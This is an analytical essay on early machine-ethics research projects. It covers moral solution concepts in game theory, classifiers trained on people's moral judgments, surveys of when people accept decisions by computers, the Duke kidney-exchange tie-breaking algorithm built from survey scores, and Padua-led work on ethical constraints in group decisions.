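Some moral distinctions do not appear in a game tree. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a runaway train is about to kill one innocent person, player 2. Player 1 can switch it to another track, where it will kill another innocent person, player 3. The payoffs are (0, −100, 0) if she does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if she switches the train, so the tree is completely symmetric. Many people think that switching the train is wrong, because player 1 would be killing someone rather than allowing someone to die. No solution concept can make this distinction, because the labels "do nothing" and "move train" in the diagram are not formally part of the game.

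The team proposed marking one action at every decision point as the "passive" one, such as leaving the train alone. This label lets a solution concept distinguish doing harm from allowing it, but someone still has to specify how much worse doing harm is before the solution concept can determine whether player 1 may switch the train to save five people.

The label also does not account for roles. In their slides, Conitzer and colleagues use the same tree for someone who can save either her own patient or someone else's. Neither option is passive, and the payoffs do not reflect her special duty to her own patient. The tree can also leave out what people deserve. A solution concept may be able to account for a player who deserves less because of something she did earlier in the game, but a crime she committed years ago lies outside the tree. The team accepted that it might have to extend the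 representation for such cases. Each extension, however, makes the general framework look more like a list of morally relevant features.

### Learning from labeled dilemmas

The learning design starts from such a list. The team would describe each dilemma by its features, ask people which actions are morally wrong, and train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled cases how to label new ones. For a driverless car, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a kidney transplant, they might include how urgently a patient needs the kidney and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Even in these narrow domains, it is hard to be sure the list is complete. Conitzer and colleagues ask, for example, whether it matters that one patient has made a large donation to medical research.

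Their main goal was to find more abstract features that apply across domains. They pointed to five "moral foundations" from a theory in moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and to the philosopher Bernard Gert's long list of morally relevant features. Besides classifying an action as right or wrong, the program could estimate how wrong it is or the probability that it is wrong.

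The slides include a simple example of such learning, a decision tree that correctly sorts eight cases, each with six yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no decision. Conitzer and colleagues do not say what the decision is, but it could be about a loan, since the tree uses a person's address, criminal record and income. A simpler rule that ignores the address, and gives a yes to anyone with an income and no criminal record, also gets all eight cases right. For a person with no address, no criminal record and no income, the tree gives a yes and the simpler rule gives a no, and nothing in the eight cases shows which is correct. With so little data, a program can easily learn to rely on a feature that should not matter.

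This is one reason to want a classifier that people can understand. Another reason, which Conitzer and colleagues share with the Andersons, is that a machine should be able to justify what it does.

The designers also have to decide what they want the program to learn. People often judge the same dilemma differently if its wording changes or it comes later in a series. A program meant to predict their judgments should reproduce these effects, but one meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid them. Conitzer and colleagues left this choice open. People also disagree with each other, for instance about whether it is wrong to lie to protect a family member. The team thought a moral AI system did not need to settle such disputes. Its designers could use the values of one person or group, combine models of many people's values by voting on each decision, or use only the values that everyone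 shares.

Conitzer and colleagues compared their two designs to Wallach and Allen's top-down and bottom-up approaches and expected the designs to work well together. Researchers could use a moral solution concept to evaluate an action, then give the result to the classifier as another feature. The classifier could in turn reveal gaps in the game theory. For instance, if people kept condemning actions that the solution concept allowed, researchers could look at what those cases had in common and try to add it to the theory.

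### The first predictions

During the first year, the team tested how well programs could predict moral judgments about a collection of short scenarios that Sinnott-Armstrong and others had published in 2015. In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. People rate how wrong this is from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). According to Kumar, the best program had predicted 55% of the ratings correctly by September 2016, compared with 20% for random guessing.

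The programs were recommender systems, like the ones streaming services use to suggest films. Such a system can predict ratings without understanding the scenarios. If two people have given similar ratings so far and one rates throwing the stapler as very wrong, the system predicts that the other will too. It can also predict a person's rating of one scenario from their ratings of others that tend to be rated similarly.

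It is hard to tell how good 55% is. When some ratings are more common than others, a program can beat random guessing by always predicting the most common one. If 40% of all ratings were "very wrong", for example, a program that always predicted "very wrong" would be right 40% of the time. A simple success rate also does not measure the size of an error, so when the answer is 5, predicting 4 counts the same as predicting 1. Later studies confirmed that people do not always give the same answer twice, so no program could get everything right.

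The test also differed from the design in the 2017 paper. A general moral framework would have to use features such as harm or loyalty to judge dilemmas that nobody has rated, which a basic recommender system cannot do because it needs earlier ratings of the same scenario. The team hoped to get something like such a framework from the recommender systems, which produce their own hidden features as they learn. It wanted to find out whether those features corresponded to principles that people could recognize, but it was still trying to interpret them when Kumar's article appeared.

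### Can a learner be better than people?

A machine that learns morality from people might never become more moral than they are. The computer scientists Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi raised this worry in 2014, and Vardi also received a grant in the 2015 round. The problem is serious for the Duke project, which hoped people would use the machine to correct their own moral mistakes. Conitzer shared part of the worry. In the Futurism interview that Kumar quotes, he said that people's answers to the same ethical tests a hundred years ago would have been much more racist and sexist, and that people a hundred years from now may condemn how we treat animals. A machine could get stuck at our current level of moral development.

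Conitzer and colleagues had two replies. One was that a program that combines many people's views may be better than any one of them, because individual mistakes cancel out. It may even disagree with some of the judgments it was trained on.

If five people judge a case independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if a shared prejudice leaves each with only a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single person. The reply therefore works for individual mistakes, such as those from haste or personal bias, but Conitzer's examples of racism and the treatment of animals involve mistakes that most people in a society make together. For those, combining more people's views would help only if the extra people came from outside the society or did not share its prejudices.

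The other reply was that machine learning may uncover general principles behind our moral judgments that we were not aware of, and that we could use these to improve our intuitions. This could also help with shared mistakes. If people learned that their judgments depended on a victim's race, for example, many would want to change them. But people would have to decide for themselves whether a pattern found by the program was a deep moral principle or a bias, so what they learned would depend on their ability to recognize a mistake once they saw it.

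Conitzer and colleagues added that moral AI was in its infancy, and that even a machine with human-level moral judgment would be a great accomplishment. That was reasonable in 2017, but it does not answer the objection.

### When people accept decisions by computers

The team also studied whether people want computers to make morally important decisions at all. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues reported surveys and experiments that the FLI grant helped fund. They recruited six groups of 88 to 154 people each through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

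The first three groups, with 296 people in total, considered 18 kinds of decision. In one scenario, a new country was writing its constitution after a revolution and had to choose how to set prison sentences. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". Those who thought computers were better at complicated tasks in general consistently leaned more towards computers, as did those who had heard about or experienced computers making the decision in question more often. The link with exposure was much weaker in some groups than in others, holding for 16 of the 18 scenarios in one survey but only 7 in the next.

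Almost nothing else mattered consistently. Age, empathy and willingness to take risks made no difference. A few measures of moral outlook were linked to people's preferences in one survey but not in the next, as often happens by chance when researchers test many measures at once. Most surprisingly, participants did not care whether a human could override the computer.

Kramer and colleagues then tried to change people's minds about kidney exchange, which they chose because participants knew little about it and were undecided about who should run it. Two groups, with 177 people in total, gave their preferences on six scenarios before and after reading a short article about kidney exchange. Some versions of the article ended by saying that some exchanges already used computers, that computers were believed to have higher success rates than humans, or both. On average, preferences about kidney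 exchange moved toward computers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale.

Oddly, the article with neither statement had a larger effect than those with only one, though the article with both had the largest effect. Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who got one piece of evidence noticed that the other was missing. In a final experiment, they asked 154 people to imagine learning that exchanges already used computers. This moved preferences 0.78 points toward computers. When they added that there was not yet enough data to say whether computers did better, preferences moved 0.29 points toward humans.

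These experiments had no group that answered twice without reading an article. Answering twice probably does not explain the change by itself, because answers about the other scenarios moved by about 0.2 points or less. But participants who had just read about computers in kidney exchange may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. If a short article can move people's answers by half a point, their original answers were probably not very firm opinions.

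Kramer and colleagues concluded that people's preferences depended on their experience with computers, not on their values. They suggested that people might come to accept AI decisions simply by seeing more of them. Kumar mentions another use for such surveys. An AI system that could accurately predict people's preferences might use those predictions to decide whether it should make a given decision itself.

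Other researchers have found more resistance. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) found that most Americans considered it unacceptable for algorithms to make decisions with real-world consequences for people. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* suggests that some of this resistance comes from a belief that moral decisions require a mind that can feel as well as think. If so, making computers more competent would not fully overcome it.

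More recent surveys support both views to some extent. Bansak and Paulson's *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024) found that people disagree about whether humans or algorithms perform better but want much the same performance from both, which fits the idea that competence is what matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI agent more also wanted to automate more. But they tended to want a human to stay involved, and they trusted teams of humans and AI more than AI alone. This is hard to reconcile with the Duke finding that a human override made no difference, unless people see working with a computer as very different from being able to overrule it.

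People's acceptance of AI also depends on its moral task. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI either for making moral decisions or for making sure people follow moral rules. The average preference for AI was higher for compliance (46.9) than for decisions (34.5). About a third of those who considered compliance mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives. Of those who considered decisions, 52% mentioned that every moral situation is unique, which is a difficulty for any system meant to learn general rules from past cases.

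## Kidney exchange: the Duke team's working example, 2017–2020

The Duke team's plan to learn from people's moral judgments went furthest in kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Rachel Freedman, an undergraduate at Duke, asked people which patients should get a kidney, turned their answers into scores, and built these into an algorithm that arranges exchanges. Freedman (2017) described the method in a thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*. Freedman then tested it in simulations with Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. They published the results in a 2018 conference paper, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, and a longer version under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*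 in 2020.

### How an exchange chooses its transplants

A kidney from a living donor usually works better than one from a deceased donor. But a friend or relative who is willing to donate may have a blood or tissue type that is incompatible with the patient's. If two such donors are each compatible with the other's patient, they can swap, and both patients get a transplant.

To find swaps in a large pool, a computer treats each patient and their donor as a pair. It draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A loop of arrows is a possible exchange. Loops usually have at most two to four pairs, because all the transplants in a loop have to happen at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who asks for nothing in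 return.

A matching is a set of loops and chains in which no pair appears twice. Every possible loop or chain c has a weight w_c, which is the sum of the weights of its transplants, and a variable x_c, which is 1 if the algorithm selects it and 0 if not. The algorithm looks for the selection with the highest total weight:

Maximize Σ w_c x_c, where each pair is in at most one selected loop or chain

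If every transplant has a weight of 1, this maximizes the number of transplants. The problem is NP-hard once loops can have three pairs, and far too complex for a person to solve in a large pool. Freedman and colleagues saw this complexity as the reason to involve a computer in such a moral decision.

Several matchings can produce the same number of transplants. In the team's simplest example, one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, because its donor will give only one kidney. Two patients get a transplant either way and the third does not. An algorithm that only counts transplants scores both solutions equally, so technical details of the software determine who is left out.

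Such choices are common. The US national program's software often finds more than one possible exchange for the same pair, according to *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, a proposal from OPTN, the network that runs the program. Real exchanges therefore give some transplants more weight than others. Freedman and colleagues complained that committees often set these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way, and they wanted a method that started from people's moral judgments.

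### Two surveys

The first survey, of 100 people on Mechanical Turk, was about which facts should count. Participants read about a country that was developing a policy for its kidney waiting list. They named at least four factors that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded factors that exchanges already use, such as medical compatibility. They also discarded categories that more people wanted to exclude than include. Eight remained:

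| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people can control, such as diet and drinking | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents, such as children | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude and mental preparation for surgery | 6 | 0 |

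The team kept the top three. The counts reflect which factors came to people's minds, which is not quite the same as which ones they would approve of. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably inflated the count for age by giving it as an example. They also note that many more people might have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked directly.

For the second survey, the team used two descriptions for each of the three categories. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. This makes eight possible profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

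Both surveys described a waiting list, not an exchange. People on a waiting list compete for a stranger's kidney that nobody has promised them, whereas patients in an exchange bring a donor with them. Nobody asked participants whether bringing a donor entitles patients to equal treatment, though some might have thought so.

### Turning choices into scores

The team combined the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into a score for each option. If profiles i and j have scores w_i and w_j, the model predicts how likely a participant is to choose i:

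P(i chosen over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

The software finds the scores that make the actual choices most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
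| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The second and third rows describe a young light drinker with cancer and a healthy young heavy drinker. The model predicts that people choose the light drinker with probability 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%. In the raw counts in Freedman's thesis, 201 of the 289 participants did so, also about 70%.

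The model does much worse with the fourth and fifth rows. It predicts that 66% of people would choose the healthy 70-year-old light drinker over the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, but only 138 of the 289 did (48%). The older patient has the higher score mainly because participants overwhelmingly preferred this profile to the other 70-year-olds, and each patient's single score reflects all seven comparisons. In the raw counts, a majority chose the younger patient in all 16 comparisons between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

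The team used this pair as the example on its 2018 poster. If only one of the two patients could get a kidney, an algorithm using the scores would choose the older one, even though a slim majority of the people it was supposed to follow favored the younger. The 151–138 split could be due to chance, so it does not prove that the public would favor the younger patient, but it gives no support for consistently favoring the older one.

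Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which the score depends only on a patient's three attributes, but they did not use it in their simulations. Its printed values appear to be next to the wrong profiles. In such a model, the score for a young heavy drinker with cancer should be the product of the scores for a young light drinker with cancer and a healthy young heavy drinker, 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038. Both papers instead print 0.038 next to the healthy 70-year-old light drinker.

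### Using the scores only to break ties

The survey never asked whether it is better to save two patients with one profile or three with another. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it would be wrong to let the scores decide such questions. Their algorithm works in two steps:

1. It gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q.
2. It replaces the weights with the patients' scores and solves the problem again, considering only matchings with at least Q transplants.

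In the blood type example, suppose the type A patient, who gets a kidney either way, is young and healthy and rarely drank, and so scores 1.000. One type B patient is a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker (0.103), and the other is a healthy 70-year-old light drinker (0.070). The two matchings are the same size, but their total scores are 1.103 and 1.070, so the algorithm chooses the one that includes the 30-year-old.

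The algorithm never gives up a transplant for a slightly larger score. If a pair could join either a two-way or a three-way exchange, and no other exchange is possible, it chooses the three-way exchange, whoever the patients are.

### What the simulations showed

The team simulated an exchange with daily matching over five years and ran each algorithm 20 times. Pairs entered and left the pool, and the team had half of the proposed matches fail because real matches often fall through for medical or practical reasons. It modeled the patients on the US national pool where possible and otherwise on the US population.

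The scores changed which patients got a kidney but had no noticeable effect on how many did. Both the standard algorithm and the one with scores matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients with each profile, whereas the one with scores matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst.

Nearly all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Patients with type O can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and donors with type AB can give only to type AB patients. Among these pairs, a high score substantially improved a patient's chances of a match and a low score substantially reduced them. Other pairs had roughly the same high chance of a match under both algorithms. An older heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type would therefore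 lose little, while one with type O would face both a shortage of compatible kidneys and low priority for them.

The second main finding was that the order of the scores matters but their size hardly does. This is reassuring, because the sizes are hard to interpret. The top profile's score is more than four times the next highest, but this reflects how consistently people chose that profile, not how much more important they thought it was to save such a patient.

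The team therefore tried scores in the same order but with tiny, equal gaps, running from 1 down to 0.993. The results barely changed, although in principle they could have. Suppose one matching includes patients with the best and worst profiles, and another of the same size includes two young light drinkers with cancer instead. The first matching scores higher under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced ones, 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little influence in the simulations, presumably because many ties require choosing between just two patients, so only the order of their scores matters.

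This also makes mistakes in the order more serious. The exact score, such as 0.07 or 0.05, would matter less, but anyone using the method would need to be fairly sure which of two patients people prefer. The poster's example shows that 289 people may not be enough to tell.

### From thesis to journal

All three versions of the study use the same surveys and scores, but they present the work differently. Several pages of the thesis's introduction are about superintelligence. Freedman retells the story of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because nobody gave it a better goal, and treats kidney exchange as a limited domain in which to practice aligning AI with human values. The conference and journal papers are mostly about problems with existing systems, such as discrimination. The only similar worry in either paper is a remark in the journal version that a computer told to minimize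 harm might decide to kill everyone.

The thesis also suggests that later versions could let patients' characteristics outweigh the number of transplants, whereas the algorithm in the published papers always chooses the largest matching. The thesis mentions that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults.

The thesis has no simulations and only predicts what the new algorithm should do. The conference paper added the simulations described above and received an honorable mention for outstanding student paper. The journal version added the full attribute counts, more detail about the participants and a longer discussion of the study's limits.

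The thesis calls the method bottom-up, while the journal paper calls the same method a hybrid, because people first choose a list of morally relevant features and the system then learns how to weigh them. "Hybrid" seems the better description, if only because the researchers imposed the principle that no preference between patients can justify saving fewer people, rather than learning it from the survey.

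### Objections to following public opinion

The most basic objection is that the public may be a poor guide. The participants were also not representative of the public, since almost half were aged 26 to 35 and almost three-quarters were white. They had no expert advice about how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects, so some may have rejected patients because they overestimated the danger.

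Freedman and colleagues reply that the study is a proof of concept and that they do not advocate using its scores in a real exchange, which would need more detailed attributes, expert advice, and input from patients, donors, surgeons and others. They add that expertise has limits, because medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. The thesis also suggests that people may be more willing to join an exchange if the public has a say in its rules. This is plausible, but the surveys did not test it.

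A majority can be wrong about morality even when it is better informed. According to the thesis, "morality is not determined by popular vote," and a separate system would be needed to stop an algorithm from learning racial bias. Leaving race out of the profiles partly solves this, but according to the journal paper, subtler biases could remain.

In later work, the team proposed correcting people's judgments before using them. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg used kidney allocation as a test case for reducing the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias. They had a practical reason to think that experts need help too, because a transplant surgeon had told them about being woken at 3 a.m. and having a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney.

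In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, Sinnott-Armstrong explained that the corrections would apply to what people themselves see as mistakes. This answers objections about haste or missing information well, but it does not help much if people reflect on a prejudice and decide to keep it.

The team included drinking as a behavior that people can potentially control and that can contribute to kidney disease. But alcohol dependence is only partly under a person's control, and the survey cannot show why participants held drinking against a patient. They may have blamed heavy drinkers for their illness or expected a transplant to do them less good. If the reason was medical, a doctor's estimate for the particular patient would be a much better basis than a public survey. If it was blame, counting drinking would punish people for their past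 by making them wait longer for a kidney, which many people would consider unfair even if a majority supported it. The team's safeguard was to use only attributes that people had proposed themselves. Responses favored counting this kind of behavior by 53 to 5, but that support does not establish that counting it is fair.

A further objection is that a single set of scores hides disagreement. Of the 289 participants, 109 chose a healthy older light drinker over a healthy young heavy drinker. An algorithm that breaks ties with the average scores would always choose the younger patient when those two competed for one kidney.

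Freedman, by then at Berkeley, made this objection to her own earlier work in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). She used the same survey answers to estimate how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies from person to person. Whenever a new patient-donor pair enters the pool, the revised algorithm randomly draws one set of priorities from this range and uses it to value the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. These priorities represent those of someone in the surveyed population, not the donor's own. The algorithm still considers only the largest matchings.

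To compare the algorithms, Freedman ranked each recipient's profile from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) according to the priorities drawn for the donor's pair. Over 50 simulated runs, the median of the average ranks was 3.24 for the revised algorithm, 3.66 for the one with a single set of scores and 4.06 for the one that ignored profiles. All three matched about 62% of patients. The revised algorithm had a large advantage in this test, however, because it was built to satisfy the same randomly drawn priorities that Freedman used for the ranking. The result shows that the algorithm works as intended, but not that people would be happier with it.

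Still, the random draws give patients with unpopular profiles a better chance than fixed scores do, and they let minority views affect some decisions. The drawback is that a patient's chances depend partly on whose priorities the computer draws. People who think similar cases should be treated the same way might prefer a fixed rule, even one they disagree with.

Both methods assume that people have reasonably stable priorities, but later experiments found that people sometimes answer the same kidney question differently when asked again. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed members of the public about kidney allocation and found that they often lacked confidence in their decisions, for instance because they had too little information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg also co-wrote the paper, so the team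 itself came to question how well such models can substitute for human judgment.

The best argument for the Duke method is that somebody has to choose between equally large matchings anyway. In The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney?*, the researchers pointed out that panels of human experts already favor some patients over others. A survey at least makes the reasons for doing so easier to examine. But a lottery could also make the choice, and in the simulations the standard algorithm gave every profile about the same chance and saved just as many people. The case for scores therefore depends on whether it is right to favor some patients over others, and Freedman and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether their results supported doing so.

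### Whether real exchanges adopted the method

There is no sign that any real exchange has adopted the method. Duke's page about its Future of Life Institute project lists papers, a poster and an online game, but no exchange that uses the algorithm.

The US national program kept using points set by its own committees. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) gives every match 100 points. It adds 100 if the patient was under 18 when registered, 150 if the patient has previously donated an organ, and up to 2,000 if the patient has antibodies that rule out most donors. It also gives extra points to patients with blood type O and to those whose donors have type AB, the hard-to-match groups that the Duke scores affected most. It gives no points for drinking habits or for surviving cancer.

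These points do more than break ties, because the program chooses the set of exchanges with the highest total. A two-way exchange that includes a patient with very rare compatibility can therefore be chosen over a three-way exchange that does not. The network's board approved the table in December 2015, before the Duke surveys, but the table only took effect in October 2019. The board had also asked for public comments, so the process was less opaque than Freedman and colleagues suggest. A more recent change listed by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, concerned blood type matching and the re-evaluation of donors.

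The British program is closer to the Duke design. According to NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the program's algorithm first applies four criteria about the number and type of exchanges, including the total number of transplants, and uses scores only to choose among the solutions that remain. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier quarterly matching run and up to 50 for antibodies. There are smaller bonuses for a good tissue match and for donors of similar age. Again, neither drinking nor public opinion is a factor.

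In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared the survey answers with those of several language models. They gave each model the same 28 choices, with 30 simulated participants per model. All the models' answers matched people's on the two best and two worst profiles, but many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, whereas people gave more weight to age.

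Two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient. Dickerson and colleagues count this as a difference from human judgment because they rank profiles by how often people chose them overall. But in the head-to-head counts from Freedman's thesis, a majority of people also chose the younger patient in each comparison. People were more divided than the models, and in the closest comparison 138 of the 289 chose the older patient.

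## Ethical principles in group decisions: the team led from Padua, 2015–2018

Freedman's kidney algorithm used people's preferences only after it had secured the largest possible number of transplants. Francesca Rossi's team at the University of Padua and four other universities wanted a more general system, in which people and machines would make decisions together based on their preferences, but within limits set by ethical principles.

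Rossi and Tulane University's Brent Venable were computer scientists who studied constraints and preferences. Brian Williams of MIT worked on scheduling under uncertainty and on space robots. The other two members were Joshua Greene, the Harvard psychologist who had spoken in Puerto Rico, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher at King's College London who worked on ethics and human rights.

In an invented case that illustrates the problem they had in mind, two doctors and a diagnostic program must decide which of three drugs, A, B and C, to give a patient. Both doctors accept the principle that nobody should get all three at once, because the combination is dangerous, and the program's designers have built in the same principle. The first doctor wants A and B, the second wants A and C, and the program recommends B and C. If they vote on each drug separately, every drug wins by two votes to one,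 so the patient gets all three.

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, warned that combining preferences alone can lead to outcomes that break ethical principles or safety constraints. They proposed representing the principles explicitly, partly because a machine without such a representation could not explain its behavior to others. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. According to Wright (2016), in *Great Innovative Idea*, it was among the winners of a competition for "blue sky" ideas at a major AI conference.

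### Rules that can bend and rules that cannot

The plan starts with hard constraints for the most basic ethical rules. If one rule is not to kill anybody, the machine discards every option in which somebody is killed, however attractive it is otherwise.

Andrea Loreggia, a postdoctoral researcher at Padua who worked on the project, wrote *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017) with Rossi and Venable. They explained how such constraints could represent a morality of duties like Kant's. An action is permissible if it satisfies all the constraints, impermissible if it breaks any, and obligatory if it is the only action that satisfies them all. They admitted that Kant's own test for actions looks nothing like a list of forbidden combinations, and suggested writing separate sets of constraints for separate domains.

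Much of everyday morality is less strict, so Greene and colleagues proposed representing it with soft constraints, whose priorities could depend on the context. A machine could override a soft constraint if an action that is bad in itself would lead to a good result overall. A "conflict resolution engine" would handle clashes between principles, but the paper does not describe how it would work.

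With soft constraints, somebody also has to decide how to combine the degrees to which an option satisfies them. Suppose a family is choosing between two care plans for an elderly man, and scores each from 0 to 1 on three principles:

| Plan | Safety | Independence | Privacy | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in every room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Two visits a day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

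Adding up the scores favors the cameras. Judging each plan by its lowest score favors the visits, because cameras in the man's bedroom do so badly on privacy. Loreggia and his co-authors thought that addition suited utilitarianism and that the lowest score suited the view that a violation on any one point should count against the whole option. Engineers already use the lowest score in safety-critical applications.

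### A CP-net for driving

Some moral views do not come with numbers. For these, the team planned to use CP-nets, which are compact diagrams of conditional preferences. Greene and colleagues give the example of preferring to drive slowly rather than fast on a country road. A slightly larger net for an ethical ranking of trips could contain three statements:

- A highway is better than a country road, because it is safer.
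- On a highway, fast is better than slow.
- On a country road, slow is better than fast.

Each statement compares only options that are the same in every other respect. Together, the three statements rank all four possible trips. Fast on the highway beats slow on the highway by the second statement, slow on the highway beats slow on a country road by the first, and slow on a country road beats fast on a country road by the third.

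To find the best trip, a computer picks the better road and then the better speed for that road. This stays quick even with many features, as long as the preferences do not depend on each other in a circle. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 options, and nobody has to rank them all by hand.

However, a CP-net often leaves two options unranked when each is better in a different respect, which is the kind of trade-off that makes ethics hard. For example, if a care robot's net contains only preferences for gentle reminders over blunt ones and for early reminders over late ones, it doesn't rank a gentle late reminder against a blunt early one.

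Comparing two given options can also take a lot of computation, even when finding the best option is easy. Loreggia and his co-authors noted that this might be unacceptable for a machine that has only a moment to choose between two catastrophic options.

### Limits on risk

A rule against injuring people is awkward for any machine that moves, because no trip is completely safe. If the rule is a hard constraint on what could possibly happen, the car has to stay in the garage. Greene and colleagues therefore proposed chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking a rule. For a car, this could mean:

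Minimize travel time, where P(injuring a pedestrian) ≤ the permitted risk

Suppose the permitted risk is 1 in a million per trip. A route past a school takes 20 minutes and has a 3 in a million chance of injuring a pedestrian. The ring road takes 26 minutes and has a 0.4 in a million chance. The car rules out the school route and takes the ring road. It would do the same even if the school route took only five minutes, whereas a car that weighed time against risk would take the school route if it saved enough time.

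Below the limit, extra safety does not affect the choice of route. If a third route took 25 minutes with a risk of 0.9 in a million, the car would take it to save one minute, even though the risk would more than double.

Someone would also have to decide whether the limit applies to a trip, a car or a whole fleet, which Greene and colleagues do not discuss. If the limit is a 1 in a million risk of injury per trip, a company whose cars make a million trips a day at that limit should expect an average of one injury a day. Their idea came from work like Williams's on space missions, where planners schedule activities so that a malfunction is less likely to ruin the mission. The question is easier there because a mission is a single project with one overall risk limit.

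### From aggregation to "fusion"

Preference aggregation means combining several agents' preferences into one ranking or choice, usually with a voting rule. Greene and colleagues wanted to replace it with what they called fusion, which would keep each agent's preferences consistent with its moral values and prevent preferences from overriding ethical principles. They asked, for example, whether one could treat the ethical principles as the preferences of an additional, imaginary group member, but they did not give a procedure for fusion.

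If ethical principles were represented as the preferences of an imaginary group member, existing voting rules could handle everything. But the other members could outvote the imaginary one, so the principles would be just another set of preferences unless that member had a veto.

In *Moral Preferences*, a 2016 talk at MIRI, Rossi showed two other places where ethics could enter a group decision. Each member could have a personal ethical ranking as well as a preference ranking, and the group could have shared ethical principles that apply to the vote itself. The drug example shows why personal ethical rankings would not be enough. Each member asked for only two drugs, so all three sets of preferences already respected the principle, and only a check at the group level can catch the problem.

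The group could rule out the combination of all three drugs and vote on the remaining combinations as wholes. Each pair of drugs would then get one vote, so the group would need to ask for second choices. This method also becomes impractical for more complicated decisions, because 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations. Greene and colleagues pointed out that political elections typically have many voters and few candidates, while groups of machines may face the reverse, so they could not simply borrow a voting rule from social choice theory.

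Rossi also suggested a test for any method of fusion. If one member's preferences become more moral, the group's choice should become more moral too, or presumably at least no less moral.

### A judge above the rules

The team knew that a constraint such as "don't kill" is much harder to write than it looks, because a machine has to work out which movements of its body would amount to killing in a given situation, or which messages would amount to lying. Greene and colleagues thought that all the main moral theories, if fully implemented, would require something like general intelligence. They supported this with evidence from neuroscience that moral judgment draws on general-purpose brain systems for imagination, self-control, value and meaning, rather than on a special module for ethics.

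Greene's research suggested a simpler starting point. In a well-known dilemma, the only way to save five people is to push someone off a footbridge. Pushing the person would save more lives but break a simple rule against killing, and most people feel some conflict but lean towards the rule. According to Greene and colleagues, the response against pushing depends on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, and the response in favour depends on part of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberate reasoning. Another part of the prefrontal cortex then seems to resolve the conflict.

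A machine could have the same structure. One component would apply simple rules to actions, another would make limited estimates of costs and benefits, and a third would weigh the results. The components could also be separate machines. The system might follow the rules at first and gradually learn when its cost-benefit estimates are reliable. It would then have some flexibility without having to calculate all the consequences of an action or go through a human childhood.

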